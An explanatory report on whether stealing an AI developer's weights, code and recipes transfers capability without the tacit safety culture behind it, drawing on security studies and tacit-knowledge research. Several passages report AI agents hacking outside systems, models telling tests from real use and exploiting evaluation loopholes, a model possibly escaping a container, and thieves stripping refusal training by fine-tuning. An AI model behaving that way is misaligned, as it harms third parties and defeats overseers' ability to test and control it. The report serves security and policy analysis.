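# Whether stealing AI capability leaves safety behind: codified capability and tacit safety culture

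## The argument and its terms

Companies that build advanced AI store most of their models' capabilities in computer files. On one view, much of what keeps those models from doing harm lies outside the files, in the people who test them, what those people learned from earlier mistakes, and who has the authority to stop a release. If this view is right, a thief who copies the files gets the capability but leaves much of the safety behind.

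Suppose an intruder breaks into a developer's network and copies the file containing its newest model. A week later the model is answering questions on rented servers in another country, as well as it ever did. The team that spent months testing it for dangerous behaviour still works for the developer, as does the manager who once held back a release because a test result looked wrong to her. The people running the copy have never met any of them, and even if the intruder also copied the test reports, they may not know which results to worry about. This report calls the developer the *originator* and whoever obtains its capability without permission the *recipient*.

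### Files, tests and safeguards

A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model does its job well. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* defines them as representing the model's knowledge. To run a language model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies these by the weights, layer by layer, to get a likely next word, then repeats the process with that word added. The computer doesn't need the training data or the people who chose it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Running a model of that size also takes a set of specialised chips, which a recipient has to own or rent.

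*Code* is the software that trains and runs the model. The *recipe* is the set of instructions for training one: the mixture of data, the settings, and the order of the steps. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner explained that stolen weights let the recipient run one finished model, while the recipe and the technical breakthroughs behind it let the recipient train the next one. He calls these breakthroughs *algorithmic secrets*, and the research institute RAND calls them *algorithmic insights*. Aschenbrenner thought stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would not do much for China.

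An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can walk a novice through making a pathogen. Such tests often leave room for doubt, and somebody then has to decide how to respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, describes how several companies released models in 2025 with extra *safeguards* because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

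Safeguards are the concrete measures against harm. Training puts some of them into the model's weights, above all the tendency to refuse certain requests. Others, such as filters, monitoring and access limits, run outside the model on the developer's own machines. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, could discover that people had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development partly because, as CBS News notes, every request passes through a system the company oversees. It then banned the accounts. When users run a model on their own hardware, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS News, "those safeguards are gone." He was talking about open-weight models, which developers publish on purpose, but a thief who copies a model's weights is in the same technical position. "Gone" is a little strong for trained refusals, which stay in the weights until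 someone removes them, as people can do.

Behind evaluations and safeguards stands *safety culture*: the shared habits, priorities and judgment by which an organisation notices danger and acts on it.

### How capability leaves a developer

Intrusion is the route most people picture. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and the governance researcher Lennart Heim explain why it is hard to prevent. They point out that the GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, and that each developer has a laptop and needs some access to the models. Developers also rely on cloud services and complex operating systems (the Linux kernel alone has more than 20 million lines of code). Any part of this software may have a security hole, though people are generally the weakest part of the system.

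An insider can take AI code without exploiting a security flaw. Aschenbrenner cites the arrest, announced in early 2024, of a Chinese national whom US authorities accused of taking key AI code from Google. Breaking into a computer system and taking an employer's trade secrets are both crimes in the United States, so "theft" is the ordinary legal word for both, even though the originator still has its own copy.

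A company can usually hire a rival's researcher lawfully. The researcher may use general skills in the new job but may not hand over trade secrets, a limit that is hard to enforce when the same person has both. Aschenbrenner worries that a Chinese laboratory could offer someone $100 million to join and bring everything they know.

The status of *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is disputed. The recipient sends the developer's model many questions and learns from the answers, without obtaining the developer's files. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes the practice as tolerated for training smaller, less advanced systems, but as a breach of the companies' terms of use when somebody replicates a leading model without authorisation. Breach of contract is much less serious than theft, but a House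 committee on China wanted the Commerce Department to "treat model extraction as industrial espionage". A draft bill would also open the way to sanctions, which suggests that its sponsors did not think existing practice went far enough. US officials have since used stronger language. Security agencies named six China-based firms in distillation campaigns, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), and in November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended imposing costs on "illicit extraction".

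Stealing access to a model is different from stealing its capability. In what security firms call LLMjacking, criminals steal the digital keys that a paying customer uses to reach a model, then run queries at the customer's expense or resell the access. *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (Infobae, 2026) describes a case, traced by the security firm Wiz, in which thieves made some 800,000 calls in 30 hours with a single key. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports cumulative charges of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut the access off. They could do so because the model stayed on its provider's servers, with whatever filters and monitoring the provider runs there, but nobody can revoke access to a weights file that thieves have copied.

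### Four premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Most of an AI developer's capability sits in things that anyone with access can copy: weights, code and written recipes.
2. The safety of its models depends to a large degree on practices and judgment that nobody can copy in that way.
3. Theft moves copyable things more easily than it moves practices and judgment.
4. The recipient does not already have equivalent practices and judgment, and does not soon build them.

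Therefore theft spreads capability with less safety than the capability had at its source.

This argument is a reconstruction. Writers on AI security defend parts of it, usually to support a different conclusion, that developers should guard their systems better.

Aschenbrenner holds the strongest form of the first premise. He says a model is "just a large file of numbers on a server", and that an adversary who steals the file has matched decades of work and trillions of dollars. His own remark about GPT-4 and its recipe qualifies this, since the file's value depends on what the recipient wants to do next, which is the subject of *What stolen weights, code and recipes let a recipient do*. Capability itself may also rest on know-how that nobody wrote down, in which case the thief would not get all of it. *The know-how that capability theft leaves behind* covers that objection. Aschenbrenner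 would probably give this objection little weight. People at quantitative trading firms have told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough to wipe out their firm's advantage, and he thinks many AI secrets are similar. This is hearsay about another industry, but it is a fair warning against assuming that unwritten knowledge must be hard to pass on.

The nearest support for the second premise comes from Ladish and Heim, who argue that work on AI safety needs the "security mindset", the practice of looking for ways an adversary, or a system's own optimisation, might make the system fail. They call it "hard to learn and harder to teach". In one of their examples, a team worries that a code-writing model might be a security threat, puts it in a Docker container (a standard way to isolate software) and considers the problem solved. The team has followed a sensible written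 rule but overlooked the possibility that a capable enough model might find a way out of the container. Ladish and Heim do hope, though, that contact with security specialists will help AI researchers acquire the skill.

However, much safety work is written down. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and anyone can download a published framework. *The parts of safety that can be copied* covers how much of safety such material captures. Bengio and colleagues also find that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A passing score is therefore weaker evidence than it was, and more depends on whoever interprets it, as *Safety culture and trained judgment* discusses.

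The third premise is nearly a truism for intrusion. It is less certain for hiring, because a new hire may bring careful habits along with the secrets. *Tacit and codified knowledge* covers how firm the line is between knowledge that people can write down and knowledge that they cannot (*tacit* knowledge). Distillation transfers only behaviour, not files or staff, so it can provide another check on the premise, which is covered in *Distillation as a test of what copying transfers*.

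Most of the disagreement will probably be about the fourth premise. Ladish and Heim want to stop "incautious actors" from building powerful AI by hacking more careful groups, and Aschenbrenner expects that a Chinese government with stolen weights might race ahead and skip precautions that a responsible American project would hope to take. Both describe recipients who care too little about safety, which is a different problem from not knowing how to achieve it. A recipient with the wrong priorities would be dangerous even if the theft also gave it all of the originator's safety practices. *What the recipient knows and wants* tries to separate the two problems.

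The word "soon" in that premise also needs care. A recipient has two *rebuild times*: the time *C* it needs to get the stolen capability working, and the time *S* it needs to build an adequate safety practice for it. The recipient runs the capability without adequate safety only if *S* is longer than *C*, and then for a period of *S* − *C*. If it receives a finished model and has chips ready, *C* could be days. If it has to train a new model from a stolen recipe, *C* might be long enough for its safety practice to catch up, provided that it tries to build one.

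The conclusion also compares the thief with the originator, so it depends on how safe the originator was. If the originator's safety is poor, a thief leaves less of it behind. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management remains voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their AI agents hacked into outside systems. Whether weaker safeguards lead to more harm also depends on who uses the model. When OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff used open-weight models for part of the investigation. They did so because, according to CBS News, the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified the defensive work as an attack.

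Aschenbrenner makes another argument, about haste, that is easily confused with this one. He writes that a lead of one or two years over China would give the United States a margin to get safety right, and that theft could shrink the lead to a month or two, so that both sides cut corners. That may be true, but it doesn't depend on safety practice being harder to copy than weights.

### The public record on stolen weights

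Among official documents, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to the conclusion. It warns that whoever steals a model's weights can run them without the developer's mitigations. Bengio and colleagues treated this as a future risk and knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

Nine months later, there was still little evidence of weight theft. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to request data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights. None of the companies commented immediately. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters report, contrasts the many reported cases of distillation with the few known cases of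 stolen weights. In mid-October the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI #192* that friendly testers had carried out most of the important recent hacks. One group of testers had got into Anthropic's internal Slack messaging system through flaws in third-party software.

Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers but is not a frontier developer, was then breached twice in October. On 9 November Fireworks said that the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* for the Chinese outlet DoNews, writes that unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers were affected. Inc. Russia also lists weights among the compromised data, but in its account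 of the second breach.

Outsiders have reached weights files without permission, and the company concerned has admitted it. This case still differs considerably from the one in the argument. None of these reports lists a finished frontier model among the losses, and the attackers appear to have been after access keys to resell, so the weights may have been incidental. Unfinished weights raise a separate problem. Developers usually do refusal training late, so someone who takes a partly trained model may get one that never learned to refuse.

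The Fireworks case also affects how much can be inferred from the larger companies' silence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has assumed that Chinese intelligence already downloads everything from American AI laboratories every night, though no public evidence supports this. But a company's statement that it has found nothing is not strong evidence that nothing was taken. In its first bulletin, according to Infobae, Fireworks reported no sign that anyone had accessed models or training data. The company corrected that a month later, after outside investigators had examined its systems.

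## Tacit and codified knowledge

The first three premises rely on a distinction between knowledge people can copy from a file and knowledge they have to learn by practice or from one another. Scholars have argued for decades about where to draw it, and some doubt that it is as firm as the word "tacit" suggests.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave tacit knowledge its name. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a large crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi noted that the police had partly solved this problem by giving witnesses pictures of noses, mouths and other features to assemble into a face. The pictures help a witness convey more of what she knows, but she still has to recognise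 the right features.

Polanyi also had a political reason to emphasise tacit knowledge. He feared that states would take control of research, as Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had done. Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the idea served him because, if part of science is too personal for officials ever to possess, only practising scientists can manage science. This doesn't make Polanyi's observation false, but it did give him a motive for thinking that nobody could extract such knowledge from the person who held it.

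*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) offers more practical definitions. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that "can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store it, copy it and pass it on without meeting. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" fully put into that form, so documents and files alone will not transfer it. The paper's everyday example is riding a bicycle. Adults teach a child to ride by showing her what to do and encouraging her through many mistakes, rather than by reading out a list of instructions.

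These two definitions overlap. Suppose an engineer could explain in an afternoon why she always sets a certain valve a little low, but nobody has ever asked her. Her knowledge counts as explicit because it can be formulated, but also as tacit because nobody has formulated it yet. Much of the later debate is about how common such cases are. The term *codified* avoids this ambiguity because it applies only to knowledge that someone has recorded.

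Skills that nobody has written down can be lost. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) gives the example of archaeologists who believe they have recovered the Stone Age craft of shaping flint. With no instructions to follow, they had to work it out again, and they can't be sure whether they found the old skill or invented a new one.

### Seven laboratories and a laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) examines how working scientists pass on a skill. In the summer of 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins located seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new device called the TEA laser.

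TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric". This type of gas laser gets its energy from an electric discharge through the gas. At anything near normal air pressure, the discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved the problem by sending the discharge across the laser's axis in pulses too short for an arc to form. Origin had a working laser early in 1968 but didn't announce it until 1970 because the work was classified. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

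The groups trying to build the laser were a government defence laboratory (Collins calls it Grimbledon), a second government laboratory and five university departments. They had plenty of written information about it. Most British scientists learned that the laser worked from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A paper in *Applied Physics Letters* followed in June, and about thirteen papers citing it then appeared each quarter. There were also preprints and internal reports.

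Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. In four of the twelve transfers Collins traced, someone went to work at the other laboratory for a time. Most of the British universities got help from Grimbledon, directly or through a colleague who knew people there. Go-betweens without practical experience were no use. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

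Contact did not guarantee success either. Attempts to build a laser after a visit often failed, which led to more visits and calls. One British group outside the seven built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

The documents fell short for several reasons, one of which Collins described many years later in a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A circuit diagram shows that a large capacitor connects to the top electrode, but not where to put it. Someone who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, while someone with only the diagram would naturally leave the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead would then be too long, and its inductance, which opposes sudden changes of current, would be too high for the laser to work.

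In other cases the source laboratories did not know what mattered. A physicist at Origin could tell only from experience that another laboratory's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this found it impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. Some physicists also held information back by answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing, so visitors had to know what to ask.

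This is a small study of one device, and Collins says that a new experimental field was probably an unusually good place to find tacit knowledge. The study also can't fully separate what was hard to write down from what rival laboratories chose to withhold. If the successful laboratories had written down everything they knew, some of their readers might have managed alone. By the time Collins published, a much fuller article had appeared, with scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American university laboratory had begun to build from it, starting with a telephone call to the article's authors. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed. His evidence supports the claim that the documents available at the time were not enough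 for these physicists, but it doesn't establish that no document could be enough.

### Left unwritten because it didn't pay

Collins later concluded that the word "tacit" was being used for three kinds of knowledge, which *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) calls relational, somatic and collective. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could describe with effort but haven't, perhaps because they are rivals or because each assumes that the other already knows. The position of the capacitor is an example. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge depends on social judgment that changes with the situation, so a person acquires it by living among those who have it. Cycling in traffic requires this as well as balance, because a cyclist has to judge what drivers expect. Collins thinks bodily skill can be explained, since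 engineers can sometimes build a machine that does the same thing. He thinks only the collective kind strongly resists explanation.

Cowan, David and Foray (2000) were more sceptical still. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, they argued that their fellow economists called knowledge tacit far too readily. Much of it is unwritten only because writing it down wasn't worth the effort. Experts also leave out whatever all their colleagues know. They may have learned it from a manual (a "codebook", in the economists' terms) so long ago that they no longer mention it. A visitor who hasn't seen the codebook then takes their conversation as evidence of a skill that can't be put into words.

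A procedure may stay unwritten because documenting it would take more time than it saves. If documenting it properly takes *F* hours, teaching it in person takes *t* hours per learner, counting the teacher's time, and learning it from the document takes *r* hours, then documenting it saves time overall once the number of learners exceeds *F* / (*t* − *r*). With *F* at 300 hours, *t* at 40 and *r* at 10, that number is ten. A team that trains one newcomer a year would need a decade to recover the time spent writing, so it may sensibly never document the procedure, and an outsider could easily conclude that the procedure cannot be written down.

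The history of laboratory technique gives the economists some support, because knowledge that is tacit in one decade may later be built into equipment that laboratories and companies can buy. Dennis describes how the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked in each laboratory only for the one technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine, and their staff need to learn how to use it instead of the original craft. Similarly, people building early cyclotrons (a type of particle accelerator) outside Berkeley often could not get them working without somebody trained in the Berkeley group that invented them, however many papers that group published. Today a company can buy an accelerator for industrial use.

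But the cost argument applies only to things that somebody knows to write down. The laboratory whose laser depended on its transformer could hardly have judged a note about the part too expensive to write, because people at the time thought the part insignificant. This gap in the economists' account is probably important for any technology whose makers don't fully understand why it works.

A more philosophical objection is that every document needs a reader with skills the document doesn't supply. Collins uses the example of school algebra. A teacher can show a pupil how to solve equations in a particular week, but there is no week in which the pupil learns to use symbols, for instance that an *x* in chalk means the same as an *x* in ink. A written list of all such rules would itself need a reader who knew how to apply them. Tsoukas (2002) goes further, claiming that people can't convert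 tacit knowledge into anything else and can only display it in what they do.

This may well be right as philosophy, but a thief only needs a document that the people he can hire can follow. If enough engineers can already read training code, the skill needed to read it gives the original developer very little protection.

### What an organisation remembers

Collins's physicists worked in small groups, where one visit could often settle a question. Large organisations can also do things that no single member could explain. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), called a firm's regular ways of doing things its *routines* and argued that these serve as the firm's memory. A firm retains a routine mostly by carrying it out. Each employee knows her own part and recognises the message or event that signals when to do it, and perhaps nobody knows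 the whole routine.

Written procedures are part of this memory, but employees also know how to interpret them, which steps their colleagues skip, and whose objection will stop the work. Nelson and Winter added that a routine is a kind of truce that settles, at least for the moment, who decides what. A recipient who copies the procedures gets the written terms without the people who agreed to them, and one who hires a single employee gets only that person's part of the routine.

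Collins would call some of this collective tacit knowledge. Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, thinks Collins has confused the claim that people learn by dealing with one another, which the evidence supports, with the claim that a group has knowledge beyond what its members know, which doesn't follow. The dispute makes little difference to someone who has stolen only files, because on either view he lacks the people. It could matter more for hiring. If Turner is right, a whole team that moves together should bring most of its shared know-how, leaving behind only the colleagues and surroundings it had adjusted to. *Safety culture and trained judgment* discusses how much of a developer's safety culture works like a routine.

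### A loaf, a recipe and a baker

Suppose a bakery makes unusually good bread. A stolen loaf is as good as a bought one, and the thief needs no skill to eat it, but he can't make another. If he steals the recipe he can try, but an instruction to knead the dough until it feels right won't help him much until he has handled a lot of dough. If he hires the baker, he can have the same bread every morning, and the baker will notice when a new sack of flour needs more water.

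The loaf is an *embodied result*, an object made using know-how that does not itself contain the know-how. Stone Age flint tools are another example, having survived for thousands of years after the people who knew how to make them had gone. In Collins's study, one British laboratory failed to build a TEA laser and bought one from a Canadian firm. Three of the seven laboratories wanted the laser mainly as a source of radiation for other experiments, and for that purpose a bought laser would work as well as one they had made.

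Some objects carry more of a person's skill than a loaf of bread does. The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka often told the story of Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer at Matsushita, whose home bread machine kneaded badly. She trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel, noticed how he stretched the dough, and worked with the engineers to add ribs inside the machine that imitated him. Nonaka saw this as converting tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, but *Rethinking Tacit Knowledge* argues that the idea of conversion misrepresents Polanyi. Either way, the machine's owner gets fresh bread without meeting the baker, though she still couldn't design a better machine. A model's weights are more like the bread machine than the loaf, since they produce new output on request, and copying them costs almost nothing.

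Talk of "tacit knowledge" in technology often runs together four different situations:

| | What it means | In the laser study | What a recipient would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit | The holder cannot fully put it into words | The experience that led an Origin physicist to suspect the transformer | Practice, or time with a skilled person |
| Unwritten | Somebody could put it into words, but nobody has | Where to put the capacitor | An answer from someone who knows, or a better document |
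| Secret | The holder knows it and keeps it back | What physicists left out when visitors asked questions | A leak, a theft or a frank informant |
| Embodied | An object carries the result | The laser from the Canadian firm | The object, to use it but not to build another |

Secret knowledge is easy to mistake for tacit knowledge, because from outside both look like something that a successful laboratory has and others lack. Lynch (2013) points out in *At the margins of tacit knowledge* that Collins classes secrets as relational tacit knowledge. This is harmless for most purposes, but it would be a serious mistake in an argument about theft, because a secret may be written out in full in a file, and a thief who copies the file has the secret.

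Not having a piece of unwritten knowledge can cause failures even when it is simple to state. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that Iranian engineers lost a number of centrifuges before they realised that assembly workers had to wear gloves, because traces of sweat unbalanced the rotors. A thief who copied every drawing could still have missed this rule.

### What a copy can do without its makers

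A practical test for the argument about theft is to ask what a recipient can do with the copied item alone and what requires help from the people who made it. Sorting everything an AI developer knows into these four groups would be hard, and the argument doesn't require it.

How much help a recipient needs from the makers depends partly on its expertise. Collins found that the number of visits a laboratory needed varied with the expertise it already had. It also depends on what the recipient wants, as the laboratories that needed only a laser beam show. A capability said to transfer only with help can usually be acquired without it. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin in building the more advanced version of the laser. Dennis similarly judges that a lack of tacit knowledge would probably not stop an illicit nuclear programme but would cause more early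 failures, higher costs and delays. The makers' help is therefore worth roughly the time and money the recipient would otherwise spend working things out.

If tacitness is a matter of degree and cost, then so is any asymmetry between capability and safety. Theft will not transfer all of one and none of the other. The argument requires only that *S*, the rebuild time for safety, exceed *C*, the rebuild time for capability, by enough to matter. The original developer has some influence over this gap. If only three of its staff know how to interpret a worrying test result, it has little reason to write their method down, so a thief will not find it in the files. If it has to train hundreds of people to do this, it will probably document the method, which a thief can then copy.

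## What stolen weights, code and recipes let a recipient do

The first premise holds that most of an AI developer's capability sits in things a thief can copy. How true this is depends on what the recipient wants to do with them. There are four possibilities:

- *Run* the model, which means giving it tasks and getting work as good as the originator's customers get.
- *Adapt* it, by training it further on new examples or connecting it to new tools.
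- *Reproduce* it, by training an equally good model from scratch.
- *Build its successor*, a better model than the originator has made so far.

### Weights

Stolen weights alone come close to giving a recipient the first ability. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security. He cited estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, before counting talent and infrastructure. Once the weights exist, he said, producing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) usually costs less than half a cent. He said a thief also needs some computing power, perhaps the model's exact architecture, and some understanding of machine learning, but called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with what it takes to produce the weights.

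Running a large model can still be expensive in absolute terms. Half a cent is roughly what it costs a company that keeps its chips busy all day, but a recipient first needs enough chips to hold the whole model in memory. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, which requires at least 15 high-end chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing the weights to half a byte each reduces that to eight chips, usually with some loss of quality. A government or a large company can easily rent that much hardware, but it's a serious expense for a small criminal group. Researchers at the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 had seen no attack that used Kimi K3 and thought it too expensive for hackers to run, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale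 Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

The recipient also needs serving software, which loads the weights, spreads them across the chips and handles requests. Free software does this for common architectures. For an unusual one, engineers have to write the missing parts, so it matters how much of the design they can work out from the weights file. Nevo thinks they can't always infer all of it. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal blog post, says that weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". The two views are probably closer than they sound. A typical weights file labels each block of numbers and records its shape, so an engineer can read off the number and size of the layers, but some of the operations between layers leave no numbers in the file. An engineer who guesses one of these operations badly wrong will usually find out at once, because the model will produce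 nonsense. The physicists who failed to get their lasers working had no such quick test for each guess.

Adapting a model takes a little more. The recipient needs examples of the behaviour it wants and somebody who knows how to fine-tune, which means continuing the training on a small set of new data. Common methods freeze most of the weights and train a small number of extra ones, so they need far less hardware than the original training. Nevo expects thieves to remove a model's guardrails by fine-tuning it. *The parts of safety that can be copied* covers which safeguards come with the file and how well they hold up.

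A weights file is much less help with the other two abilities. It contains the result of training, but a thief can learn little from it about the data, the order of the steps or the failed attempts. Banerjee points out one exception. If the stolen model is good at AI research, the thief can use it to help develop the next model. In his hypothetical example, a lagging country steals an unreleased model that makes its developer's research five times faster, and gets the same speedup. The country would still need chips for the experiments. But the exception will matter more as models do more of the research, and it applies mainly to models their developers haven't released yet.

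Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, estimated in April 2026 that the weights of a leading model take up several terabytes, and judged stealing them "non-trivial but possible" (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). A three-terabyte file takes less than seven hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. A thief who sends only one megabit per second to avoid attention needs about nine months. A developer can therefore make this kind of theft very slow by limiting and watching the traffic that leaves its servers.

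Such limits do less against an employee with legitimate access. Nevo asks listeners to imagine a chief executive who lets 50 people read the weights and is 98% confident in each. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one leak is nearly two in three. This assumes that the employees act independently and that 2% doubt about someone means a 2% chance that they leak, so it illustrates how small risks add up and isn't an estimate of the actual risk.

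### Code

Serving code shows a thief who has the weights how to run the model, but it is useless without them. Training code gives a recipient with chips and data a start on reproducing the model.

Code is harder to guard than weights because developers need it on their own machines. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that a complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines, which they count as a protection because nobody can memorise it all and walk out with it. But that size does little to stop someone copying files, since fifty thousand lines of fifty characters each come to 2.5 megabytes, about a millionth of a three-terabyte weights file. Thieves also take code in bulk. CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026) describes a group called Crimson Collective that claimed to have taken 570 gigabytes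 from 28,000 private projects at a software company. The figure is the group's own, and the company wasn't an AI developer, but an average of 20 megabytes per project is plausible.

Stolen code is more useful the more closely the recipient's equipment resembles the originator's. Engineers write training code for particular chips, networks and internal tools, so a recipient with different ones has to rework it. The case of Linwei Ding, the former Google employee whose arrest Aschenbrenner cited, is an extreme example. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act, and Toner told the Senate that much of what he took concerned Google's own TPU chips. She considers stolen chip designs of limited use to anyone without access to the most advanced chip factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

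Training code also doesn't contain the training data, but a thief may be able to get that separately. Toner described a breach in April 2026 at Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. Hackers took four terabytes of data, and she thought much of it could probably help train advanced models.

### Recipes and algorithmic insights

In a 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define *algorithmic insights* as novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or other desirable features. Some apply before or during the main training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after that training or make it cheaper to run. The definition excludes weights, raw data, computing power and anything already public. Algorithmic insights include the kind of knowledge in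 a training recipe, but the category is broader, because a single prompting trick can count. A thief can look for a recipe in several places, because it usually exists in code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who wrote it.

The researchers held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 specialists in AI research and security, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. They combined the results with follow-up interviews and a literature review. The specialists judged which methods of theft would be feasible for each of five classes of attacker, ranging from one amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state operation with a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

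Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect. The first is size and complexity, since a thief can remember a few lines but not an entire training system. The second is access, or how many employees need the insight for their work. The third is the medium, because different thieves target laptops, slides and people. The fourth is observability, or how much outsiders can infer from the product. Anyone who used an early reasoning model could see that it worked through a problem before answering, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

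Two other properties affect the insight's value to a thief. *Transferability* is how well it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. *Shelf life* is how long it stays useful before someone finds a better technique or discovers the same one independently.

An insight's value has little to do with how easy it is to protect. The workshop participants thought the attention mechanism, a central part of the transformer architecture behind today's language models, was simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Toner likewise says that algorithmic secrets often come to a few sentences or even one. Someone who can read staff messages may therefore not need the code. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took proprietary information about how the company develops its technology.

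The workshop participants worried most about human sources, including employees who say too much at conferences or over dinner. They thought even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees or exposed passwords. The study's benchmark for defending the most sensitive insights against the strongest attackers includes isolated buildings, a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and possibly living quarters on site. By contrast, RAND's earlier benchmark for weights begins with keeping them on servers and off laptops, which a company can realistically do. These are expert judgments about what attackers could do, and the researchers didn't try to measure how much any particular stolen insight would help.

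Like Aschenbrenner, they contrast weights, which give a thief immediate, deployable capability, with insights, which help with every model the thief goes on to build. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. A thief who had learned of it before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have made every later model more usable and better aligned with what people want. (So a stolen recipe can bring some safety with it.) The thief would still have needed enough chips, data and engineers to train a model, but without them could have sold the insight to someone better equipped.

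A well-equipped recipient could gain a lot. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a laboratory whose methods are two years out of date needs eight times the leader's computing power to get the same result. Stealing every missing insight would be like acquiring eight times as many chips. The gain from theft would be smaller in practice, because some of the insights are published anyway.

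Good methods don't remove the need for resources. The study uses the Chinese company DeepSeek to show how much efficient algorithms can achieve, without suggesting that it stole them. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but this excluded earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts estimated its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

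A small team with little money could still use some stolen insights, because methods that improve a finished model are often cheap to apply and the team could download a model for free.

| | Run | Adapt | Reproduce | Build the successor | Carrying it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, with enough chips and serving software | Yes, with examples and some skill | Little help, though a thief with a copy may not need to | Only as far as the model can do AI research | Terabytes, usually on guarded servers |
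| Code | Only with weights | Saves work for someone with weights | Helps, given data, suitable chips and engineers | Saves engineering time | Megabytes or gigabytes, on many machines |
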